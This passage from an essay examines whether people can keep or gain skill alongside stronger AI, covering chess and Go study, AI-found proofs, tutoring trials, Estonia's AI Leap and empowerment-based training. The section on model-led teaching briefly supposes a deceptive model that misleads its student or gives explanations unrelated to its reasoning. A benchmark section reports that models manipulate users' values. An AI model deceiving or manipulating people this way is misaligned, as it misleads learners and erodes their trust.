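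How players study probably matters too. Fanatical Futurist (2026) says that Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, spends most of his waking hours before a match with KataGo, trying to work out why it chose each move. Students learn from worked examples in a similar way, by explaining each step to themselves, but nobody can tell Shin whether his explanations are right. A commenter on *how go players disempower themselves to ai* says that chess players who memorise long sequences of computer moves struggle as soon as the game departs from those sequences.

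### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero knows

Instead of leaving players to guess at a program's ideas, researchers can look for them inside it. AlphaZero, also from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess ideas in its network anyway, so the program and its human students have some common ground. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for ideas that people lack. They worked as follows:

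1. They collected positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one stronger than the other, preferred different moves. The ideas behind such moves are likely to be ones the program learned late in its training.
2. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it considered and rejected. AlphaZero represents each position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for a set of weights that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step, with as many weights as possible at zero. They called each set of weights a concept.
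3. They checked whether each concept was teachable. They trained an early version of AlphaZero, which rarely found the right moves, on examples of the concept and tested it on fresh ones. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
4. They checked whether each concept was new, by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100.

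To see how the second step works, suppose the list had only three numbers, (2, 5, 1) on the chosen line and (4, 1, 1) on a rejected one. The weights (0, 1, 0) give the chosen line a score of 5 and the rejected line a score of 1, so the second number may stand for something AlphaZero was aiming at. The real lists had up to 16,384 numbers.

Four grandmasters who had all held a world title then tried puzzles based on 13 of the surviving concepts. Next they saw AlphaZero's solutions, without any explanation or name for the concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

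| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it somewhere else, to provoke a pawn move that weakened the opponent's king, and then brought it back. The weakness allowed a queen sacrifice several moves later. The grandmaster called the idea "clever" and went from solving none of the four puzzles on that concept to two of four new ones.

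The study had no control group, so the grandmasters may have just learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think such experienced players already look for them. A fairer test would have included other grandmasters who saw AlphaZero's play in unrelated positions. The researchers made that comparison when they trained the early version of AlphaZero, but not with people. A position counted as "solved" if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the test didn't measure whether anyone won more games afterwards.

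The result is also less certain than the paper suggests. Scores rose on 8 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but the usual formula gives at least 0.32 for those counts. Even with the larger error, the gain is probably not just luck.

A larger experiment did have control groups, though its lesson was much simpler. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026), 1,155 people collected points by moving through networks. The best strategy was to accept three small losses early to reach the largest rewards. Of the 600 people in the 15 groups without machines, only one discovered it. Another 15 groups began with three programs among their eight players, and later players learned by watching earlier ones.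 In 9 of those groups, people were still using the strategy four generations of players later. Many understood it, since roughly 30% to 50% of people in each generation described it in writing.

### Proofs that computers check and people don't understand

Mathematicians now face the same problem on a much larger scale. In *A New Consciousness of Mathematics*, Panidapu distinguishes between producing a proof, verifying it and digesting it (turning it into understanding). AI has sped up the first two, but the mathematician Terence Tao calls digestion "subjective and human-paced".

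In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, with the help of Claude. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that the formal proof fills 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Reading one line a second, day and night, would take more than six months. The length exaggerates the difficulty, since Lean spells out steps that mathematicians skip. But even a short proof can pass every check without helping readers understand why the theorem is true.

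This happens in school algebra too. The numbers 5 and 13 are each the sum of two squares (1 + 4 and 4 + 9), and so is their product, 65 (16 + 49). One proof that this always works is to multiply out (a² + b²)(c² + d²) and rearrange the result as (ac − bd)² + (ad + bc)². Anyone can check the algebra, but it looks like a lucky accident. A second proof uses complex numbers. The square of the length of a + bi is a² + b², and multiplying two complex numbers multiplies their lengths. This explains why the product is also a sum of two squares, and a student can use the same idea in other problems.

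Mathematicians have started to look for reasons behind some of the AI results. In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI-found method for multiplying matrices, which are square tables of numbers. Doubling the width of the tables multiplies the work by about 4.8 with this method, compared with 8 for the method students learn. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that outside researchers have since re-proved the result. *OpenAI Claims It Has Proved the Exact Limit of Matrix Multiplication* (Faisal, 2026) mentions an independent version by Rafael Pass. Shpilka's *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (2026) also appeared within weeks. A re-proof is better evidence of understanding than a computer check, because people usually have to know which parts of an argument matter before they can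 rebuild it. It is weaker evidence if they used AI to rebuild it.

Close reading can also reveal things that a proof checker would miss, because a checker confirms only the statements people give it and doesn't identify which ones are interesting. In November OpenAI released a 111-page proof that no method can do fundamentally better. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that two outside mathematicians found a second major result in the proof that nobody at OpenAI had noticed. It shows that circuits that decide whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list.

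Mathematicians have so far reported few other lessons from these proofs. *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (Letovsky, 2026) mentions complaints that OpenAI's recent proofs provide no insight. *Even more on AI and math*, written by a researcher after AI solved one of their open problems, expresses doubt that there are enough people to understand all the proofs in depth. Some mathematicians do learn from the models in conversation. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, having other models check the arguments for errors, and then reading the arguments critically.

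How much the shortage of understanding matters depends on what mathematics is for. *The fall of the theorem economy* (Bessis, 2026) quotes the mathematician Bill Thurston's view that mathematics produces "clarity and understanding", not theorems by themselves. By that standard, a proof that nobody understands is unfinished. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), András Juhász of Oxford argues for expanding public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries. He wants to preserve people's ability to explore mathematics but sees no reason to leave problems unsolved for their sake.

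### Having the model teach

The grandmasters had to find the idea behind AlphaZero's moves by themselves, but a language model could help with that. *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model should actively teach people what it knows. Interpretability researchers usually study how an AI system works by examining its insides. In *agentic interpretability*, the model uses a long conversation to work out what the person knows, and offers explanations and exercises without being asked.

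Kim and colleagues imagine a version of AlphaZero that can talk. It might give an unfamiliar idea a new name, such as "super_chess_37", find out which parts of it a player already understands, and set puzzles that gradually teach the rest. This would be a form of scaffolding in which the machine acts as the skilled teacher and finds the player's zone of proximal development.

They suggest testing whether the player can predict where the idea applies in new positions. If researchers can't compare those predictions with the model's judgement, they could check whether the player's chess rating rises. The rating is the better measure of skill, since a player could learn to recognise super_chess_37 without winning more games.

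Kim and colleagues proposed this but did not test it. They point out that models often can't accurately explain why they behave as they do, just as native speakers can produce correct sentences without being able to state the grammar. A model could therefore give a fluent explanation that has little to do with how it chose its move, and a player weaker than the model would struggle to notice. A deceptive model could mislead its student on purpose. Kim and colleagues accept that examining a model's internals is better for high-stakes safety work, and want people to learn what they can while models are mostly cooperative. Combining the two methods might help, because concepts extracted from the network, as in the chess study, don't depend on the model's own explanations.

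### Skill that may not fit in a human head

Even a perfect teacher might be unable to pass on all of AlphaZero's skill, because part of it comes from examining far more positions than a person can. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the chess study, notes that people can't acquire this computing capacity but may still learn ideas the program found with it.

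How hard an idea was to find doesn't reliably predict how hard it is to learn. The programs in the network experiment needed 20,000 practice rounds to find a strategy that can be stated in one sentence. But Brinkmann and colleagues found in pilot tests that people could not learn or pass on strategies that required long, precise sequences of moves. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, as a machine whose discoveries have not yet given people new intuitions.

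Chess provides an extreme example of computer skill that people may be unable to learn. Computers have worked out perfect play for every position with seven or fewer pieces, and in one of them the winner needs 549 moves to force checkmate. Strong players can see little pattern in most of those moves. If there is no pattern to find, a better explanation won't help, and people can only look the moves up. Nobody knows how much of the skill of today's AI lacks a pattern that people could learn.

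The machines also keep improving. In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, 3–0. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* reports that its successor beat that version 89–11 a few months later. Professional players also improved over the same period, but *Computers and chess masters* cites an estimate that their gain levelled off at about two percentage points in less than two years.

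A professional Go player who trains with KataGo would probably beat an equally talented player from 2015 but would still lose to KataGo. Similarly, if mathematicians keep wanting to learn from AI, they may understand more theorems every year but a smaller share of those AI has proved.

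## Extending the approach from schools to a civilization

A teacher can take away a pupil's chatbot and test whether she has learned to add fractions, but nobody can do that to a whole country. Skill-building help is workable in a school largely because people agree on who is learning, someone controls access to the answers, learners take a test alone, everyone expects the help to end, and independence brings a reward. A society that uses advanced AI has only some of these conditions and would have to create the others.

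### What a school has and a society lacks

In a classroom everyone knows who the learner is. Outside school this is less clear, because an adult may want to learn one task and have a machine do twenty others, and nobody could learn them all. A society only needs enough people who can reconcile accounts and enough who can design a bridge, so the learner could be a group, such as the next generation of engineers. Many governments already plan how many doctors to train. Planning for skills that employers no longer pay for would be harder, because someone would have to choose the skills and find the money.

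Even schools struggle to control access to AI answers. Education Week's *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?* (2026) reports that New York City banned elementary and middle school students from using generative AI, while Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students. These bans can protect lessons but not homework, which is where pupils in the Chinese study outsourced their work. Adults are harder to restrict. A company whose assistant held back answers would lose customers to its rivals, and anyone with the right hardware can download a capable model and run it privately. A society can probably control access only in particular places, such as exam halls and flight simulators.

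The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, tests adults' unaided reading, numeracy and problem-solving in its Survey of Adult Skills. In the latest round, from 2022 and 2023, only Finland and Denmark had clearly improved in literacy over the previous decade. Chatbots arrived too late to explain the poor results elsewhere, so the survey is a useful baseline. No similar test shows whether a country could run its hospitals without AI. Switching the AI off to find out would be reckless, but hospitals could hold drills without it, one department at a time.

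Pupils eventually leave school, but few people expect AI assistance to end, so by Pea's definition it is a division of labour rather than scaffolding. A society could set a smaller goal, such as keeping enough skill to catch serious mistakes and get through an outage of a few weeks. Even that would get harder as AI takes on work that no person has ever done.

Exams reward pupils for what they can do alone, but most employers pay for output. Rules can give adults a reason to keep practising. Airline pilots must have made recent landings to keep carrying passengers, and chess tournaments ban computer help, so players still have a reason to train even though programs can beat all of them. A similar rule for accountants would cost their clients money, and the benefit would be hard to see in any one year.

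### When sensible reliance leaves everyone worse off

People may let valuable skills lapse because some of the benefit of learning goes to others. A programmer who fixes a rare bug and posts the solution online helps hundreds of strangers, yet gains little beyond a working program. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model around this gap between what learning is worth to the learner and what it is worth to everyone.

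A simple version, with invented numbers, has 100 bookkeepers who handle unusual cases. Working out these cases takes each bookkeeper 6 points of effort a year and makes their own decisions worth 10 points. It also produces lessons worth 0.1 points to each of the 100 the following year, after which the lessons are out of date. An AI then gives each bookkeeper advice worth 6 points for no effort, so working out the cases adds only 4 more points.

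| | No AI, everyone works cases out | AI, everyone still works cases out | AI, nobody works cases out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own decisions | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| Effort | −6 | −6 | 0 |
| Lessons from last year | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Total for each bookkeeper | 14 | 14 | 6 |

Every bookkeeper has a good reason to work cases out until AI arrives. Each then does better by stopping, whatever the others do, because working cases out takes 6 points of effort and now improves decisions by only 4 points. In the first year they all get 16 points, since they still have last year's lessons. After that they get 6, less than half of what they had before the AI. No single bookkeeper can fix this, because one who went back to working cases out would lose about 2 points.

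Reliance can also leave everyone better off. Before counting the shared lessons, the AI's advice leaves each bookkeeper 2 points ahead (6 for no effort, instead of 10 minus 6 for effort). Everyone therefore gains overall if the lessons were worth less than 2 points, and loses if they were worth more. With lessons worth 10 points, as in the example, everyone still gains if the AI itself can supply more than 8 of those points.

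The full model adds a feedback loop. *General knowledge*, such as how diseases work, makes it more worthwhile to learn about a particular case, such as one patient's symptoms. When people learn less, the shared stock of general knowledge shrinks, which gives the next generation less reason to learn. The stock also needs constant renewal because the world changes.

Whether this loop ends in collapse depends on how sharply people cut their effort when the return to it falls, which economists call the *elasticity* of effort. At an elasticity of 4, a 10% fall in the return cuts effort by about 34%. Below 4, AI that gives better personal advice lowers the stock of general knowledge, but the stock settles above zero. Above 4, a society can sustain its general knowledge only if it starts above a tipping point. Otherwise the stock declines towards zero. More accurate AI raises the tipping point,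 and past a certain accuracy the stock declines towards zero wherever it starts.

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out, in a critique of the model, that nobody has measured this elasticity. It probably varies a lot between fields. Medical students can't cut their effort much because their training is compulsory, but a hobbyist programmer can stop reading documentation at any time.

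The model's bleakest results also depend on an assumption about what AI can do. In the basic version, AI gives advice about a person's own case but never adds to general knowledge, and the advice is worthless to anyone who lacks the general knowledge to use it. That would poorly describe a system that uses medical knowledge and the patient's records to recommend a drug. It also doesn't fit mathematics, where AI has proved theorems that people had not. Acemoglu and colleagues do consider AI that makes its own discoveries, in which case general knowledge never falls to zero, though better personal advice still lowers it. But they vary the quality of advice and the rate of discovery separately. If the same systems get better at both, general knowledge could rise or fall.

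Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the generations in the model don't overlap. Each makes one choice about effort and is then replaced by the next. Real communities include older people who learned before the new tool arrived and can teach others, which might slow a decline. If the young never learned enough to take over from them, this would only delay the decline.

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could suspend AI advice until knowledge recovers and then permanently limit its accuracy. In medicine, that would mean deliberately giving some patients worse advice for the sake of later ones, which few voters would accept. The regulator would also need to know where the tipping point is. Acemoglu and colleagues also recommend better sharing of what people learn, which is much easier to defend. In the model, better sharing always helps because each person's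 effort then benefits more people. Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) gives open repositories and professional networks as examples. It also cites falling activity on Wikipedia and on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, as suggestive evidence of the problem. The drop in Stack Overflow questions shows that programmers share less there, but it doesn't show that they know less, since many of the missing questions may have been ones the site had already answered.

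### Lost apprenticeships

Some knowledge never appears online because the people who have it can't fully put it into words. Trainees pick up this *tacit knowledge* by working alongside experts. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models what happens to this knowledge when machines take over junior tasks.

In Ide's model, a novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as good as that expert. The best experts each take on several novices, so the best methods spread and the economy grows. With automation, each expert needs fewer novices. Even if every novice still finds work, those the best experts no longer hire go to weaker experts, learn worse methods and later teach those methods to others.

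Novices would gladly pay to stay with the best experts, but they have no savings, and a bank can't repossess a skill if they fail to repay a loan. They can offer only their labour, which automation has made less valuable. The experts therefore have little reason to consider what their former trainees would have gone on to achieve.

The table shows total output, calculated from the numbers in one of Ide's illustrations. Machines are twice as productive as novices, and new automation reduces the number of novices each expert needs from 1.7 to 1.2. Output without the new automation starts at 100.

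| Generation | Output without new automation | Output with new automation |
|---|---|---|
| When the automation arrives | 100 | 168 |
| One generation later | 130 | 184 |
| Two | 170 | 202 |
| Three | 222 | 221 |
| Four | 289 | 242 |

Automation raises output by 68% immediately, but slows its growth from 30% a generation to 10%. By the third generation, the economies with more and less automation produce about the same output, and after that the more automated one falls further and further behind. Ide's discount rate implies that a generation here is ten years, so the losses would take about three decades to appear. Any study in the first 20 years would find that automation had made people richer. When all future output is added up at that discount rate, automation leaves society about a sixth worse off, even if the machines cost nothing.

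These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not a forecast. The result could also reverse if AI let the best experts run so many more projects that they took on more novices than before. New kinds of work for novices would also speed up growth. Ide cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% compared with other firms, while senior employment held steady. But a Danish study found little measurable effect on earnings, and none of this research tracks the model's main concern, whom the displaced juniors now learn from.

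In *Training in the Age of AI*, Garicano and Rayo (2025) ask whether anyone would still offer the apprenticeship. A firm that trains a junior risks losing them to a rival that paid nothing for the training. Firms have traditionally covered this risk by having juniors do profitable routine work while they learn. In *The AI Becker problem*, published on Silicon Continent, Garicano gives the example of a law firm that bills $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year lawyer to review contracts. If AI reviews the contracts, the junior can no longer pay for training that way.

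AI also makes fully trained lawyers more productive, which gives firms a reason to keep training them. Garicano and Rayo compare the output of a fully trained person with that of a novice who knows just enough to outperform AI. If the ratio is above the mathematical constant *e* (about 2.72), training is at least as profitable as before AI. Suppose AI alone can do legal work worth $100,000 a year, and a fully trained lawyer using AI produces $300,000. The ratio is about 3, so the firm still has reason to train. If AI improves until it can do $150,000 of work alone and the lawyer produces $350,000, the ratio falls to about 2.3. The firm may then no longer find it worthwhile to train a successor, even though the lawyer is more productive than before.

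A ratio below *e* doesn't guarantee that training will end, and firms differ from the model in many ways, but employers can still track the ratio. In *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?*, Abraham Kim (2026) lists possible remedies, including government grants or loans, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a time after training. Silicon Continent reports that Singapore refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Subsidies like these could pay for the practice that the accounts office can't afford, if certification depends on what the trainee can do alone.

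### What earlier tools and mass teaching suggest

Automation has often moved skill elsewhere instead of destroying it. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) describes two patterns. When machines take over the simpler parts of a job, as computers did for accounting clerks, the remaining work needs more expertise, so fewer people can do it and their wages rise. When machines take over the hardest parts, as computers did for inventory clerks, more people can do the job and wages fall. Both patterns are compatible with Ide's model, since a job can require more expertise while becoming harder to enter. Past automation also left people with plenty of other work that machines could not do, but AI that surpasses people at most tasks may not.

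Mass literacy is a more encouraging precedent, because it shows that almost a whole population can learn a difficult skill. Our World in Data estimates that about one adult in eight worldwide could read in 1820, and about seven in eight can now. Most Swedes could read by the end of the eighteenth century, before Sweden had a national school system. Egil Johansson's *The History of Literacy in Sweden* (1977) describes a campaign that followed a church law of 1686. Parents taught their children at home, and the clergy regularly tested every household and recorded the results. The church could refuse communion or marriage to people who failed to learn. Far fewer Swedes could write, which the clergy did not test.

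The Swedish reading campaign had nearly everything that makes skill-building help workable in a school, including a test and a powerful reward. It also suggests that people learn the skills their society tests. But Swedish villagers had no machine that could read to them whenever they liked, and few people today would want the state to make marriage depend on a test.

Cheap AI tutors could make a new campaign much less expensive and reach people who never had a good teacher, whom the models of lost apprenticeship leave out. The best test of this is a World Bank trial in Benin City, Nigeria, reported in *From Chalkboards to Chatbots* (De Simone, Tiberti and colleagues, 2025). The trial offered secondary-school pupils, typically aged 15, twelve after-school English sessions of 90 minutes over six weeks. Pupils worked in pairs with Microsoft Copilot, a free chatbot that ran on GPT-4. Teachers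 gave the pupils opening prompts that told Copilot to act as a tutor, then walked around the room to keep the pupils on task.

On a pencil-and-paper test afterwards, pupils who had won a place by lottery scored 0.24 SD higher in English than those who had not. They also scored 0.21 SD higher on their ordinary end-of-year English exam, which covered much more than the sessions had. The second result is especially valuable because the schools wrote the exam without the programme in mind.

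However, the control group got no extra sessions, so the gain includes the effect of up to 18 more hours of supervised English. The trial shows that the whole package works, but not how much the chatbot added. About half of the control group and a third of the chatbot group missed the final test, though De Simone and colleagues found that the benefit remained after a cautious correction for this. The result depends more heavily on one large school. Without it, the gain on the overall test, which also covered AI and digital skills, falls from 0.31 to 0.16 SD. Pupils who were already doing well gained more, as did those from better-off families, so the programme helped people with few advantages but did not close the gaps between them.

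De Simone and colleagues estimate that a full school year would raise scores by 1.2 to 2.2 SD. This extrapolates from six weeks of evidence to a programme six times as long, and assumes that the last session would teach as much as the first. A gain of that size would be about as large as the one Bloom reported for personal tutors, which later research has not supported.

### Estonia's national programme

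Estonia is working closer to the scale of a society with AI Leap, a programme to give students and teachers free AI tools and training in how to use them. The Ministry of Education and Research announced it in *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* (2025). AI Leap follows Tiger Leap, which brought computers and the internet to all Estonian schools in the 1990s.

AI Leap's learning app asks students questions instead of giving them answers. e-Governance Academy reports that the app emphasizes learning skills, such as monitoring their own thinking, more than knowledge, which Estonian schools already teach very well. Students said they enjoyed the app, and many worried about the long-term effects of the AI they already used. Their worry is some reason for hope, since people who want to keep a skill may accept help that takes longer.

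Use so far has been modest. The app became available to all students in the programme in late January 2026. By March, according to Apolitical, 7,700 had activated an account, and just under half of those used it weekly. If the number of eligible students was close to the nearly 20,000 in the programme's research study, fewer than one in five used it weekly. *Tehisaru* (2026), an article in the Estonian teachers' newspaper Õpetajate Leht, draws on visits to five upper secondary schools and interviews with 22 students and 11 teachers. It says the biggest surprise was the gap between schools, and that people at some schools didn't even know how to create an account. A national programme therefore doesn't give every student the same help.

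OpenAI and the University of Tartu are running a study, including a randomized trial, that will matter more than these early figures. Apolitical said findings were due later in 2026, but the researchers do not seem to have published any by early December. Nobody can yet say whether AI Leap has made Estonian students more capable.

The government expanded the programme before learning the answer. Plans described by the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform would bring in vocational schools and new 10th-graders from September 2026, for a total of 38,000 students and 2,000 teachers. The expansion is understandable because students will use chatbots anyway, but it leaves fewer students without the app for comparison. AI Leap also commissioned an independent risk analysis from ethicists in Tartu. Õpetajate Leht's *Tartu ülikooli eetikakeskuse töörühma analüüs toob esile tehisaru peamised riskid hariduses*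 (2026) reports that they identified 12 risks, including unreliable assessment and harm to the Estonian language, and concluded that AI can strengthen education only if educational aims steer the technology.

Estonia and the two American school districts have made nearly opposite choices, and neither is based on evidence about effects over several years. If all three tested how students perform without AI in the same way, they could learn from each other.

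### Training AI to leave people more capable

Schools cover only part of most people's lives. Some researchers therefore want to make human capability an aim of the AI system itself. Their usual starting point is *empowerment*, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv defined in 2005 as a measure of how much an agent's actions can affect its future:

empowerment = the largest possible mutual information between the agent's actions and what happens next

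*Mutual information* measures how much an observer learns about the outcome from knowing the action. When each action has a definite result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. Someone who can reach 8 different rooms has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If a robot unlocks a door that leads to another 8, the person has log₂ 16 = 4 bits. The main attraction of the idea is that the robot doesn't need to know which room the person wants. Yuqing Du and colleagues (2020) used empowerment to train assistants in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*.

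Evan Ellis and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to a programming assistant in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*. Their assistant writes the next stretch of code only as far as it is predictable from what the programmer has already written. It stops where the code could go several ways, because the programmer has a real decision to make there. In a study with 18 people, 78% preferred it to a standard assistant. It made 38% fewer suggestions, and people accepted a larger share of them.

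Rewarding empowerment is a promising way to keep people in charge of their work, but it doesn't necessarily build skill. Empowerment measures what a person can bring about while the assistant is there. A machine that instantly obeyed every order would greatly empower its owner, but might leave the owner unable to do anything alone. Ellis and colleagues did not test what programmers could do after losing the assistant. To reward skill, a designer would have to measure empowerment with the assistant switched off, which amounts to measuring unassisted performance. This would not work with a simulated person who never learns, like the simulated student that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used to train a tutor.

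The measure also becomes harder to apply with more than one person. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025), by Claire Yang and colleagues, showed in small simulated worlds that an assistant which increases one person's empowerment can reduce another's, for example by blocking the other person's way. In a society, giving one person the power to decide something often means others don't have it, so somebody would have to decide whose empowerment counts.

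Benchmarks more directly check how assistants treat people. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues, tested AI models on six kinds of behaviour, including whether they leave important decisions to the user and encourage learning. One language model wrote the users' messages and another scored the replies. Support for human agency was low to moderate overall and did not reliably improve as models became more capable. Anthropic's models scored best overall but worst at avoiding manipulation of users' values, so a single total would hide a serious weakness. Because the benchmark scores only what a model says in a conversation, it can't show whether people end up more capable. In trials with students, richer conversations have poorly predicted that outcome.

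### Competence in a world with superintelligence

All of this evidence comes from people using AI they could still do without. No one has run an experiment on a society living for decades with AI that is better than people at everything, so arguments about human competence in such a world are extrapolation or philosophy.

In the essay series *The Fun Theory Sequence* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, asked what would make life worth living once people could have almost anything. Doing things for oneself is a large part of his answer. In *High Challenge*, he argues that a good future would replace dull and painful difficulties with better ones instead of removing difficulty altogether. *Living By Your Own Strength* points out that hunter-gatherers made their own bows and baskets, while modern people depend on tools they don't understand and couldn't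 make.

*Harmful Options* comes closest to the problem of the chatbot that always has the answer. Yudkowsky imagines a video game in which an easy way through is visible at every step. Players could ignore it, but having to keep resisting would spoil the game. Many of the programming students who had a "See Solution" button would probably recognise that temptation. In *Free to Optimize*, he considers a superintelligence that improves the basic rules people live under and otherwise lets them run their own lives. This would be an extreme version of a tutor that prepares the problem and then lets the pupil solve it.

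These essays give a reason for human skill that doesn't depend on its usefulness. Someone may want to prove a theorem or bring up a child well even if a machine could do it better. The argument is about values, so experiments can't settle it, though the popularity of chess suggests that many people feel this way. Yudkowsky would accept that the argument has a limit, since a superintelligence that let people die so that doctors could have the satisfaction of finding the cure would be monstrous. The case for holding back help is much stronger when the only harm is delay.

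Others doubt that competence would be enough. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI did that work, people could be better educated than ever and still lose their influence. Skill would help them notice the problem, but they would also need the power to fix it, which a tutor cannot provide.
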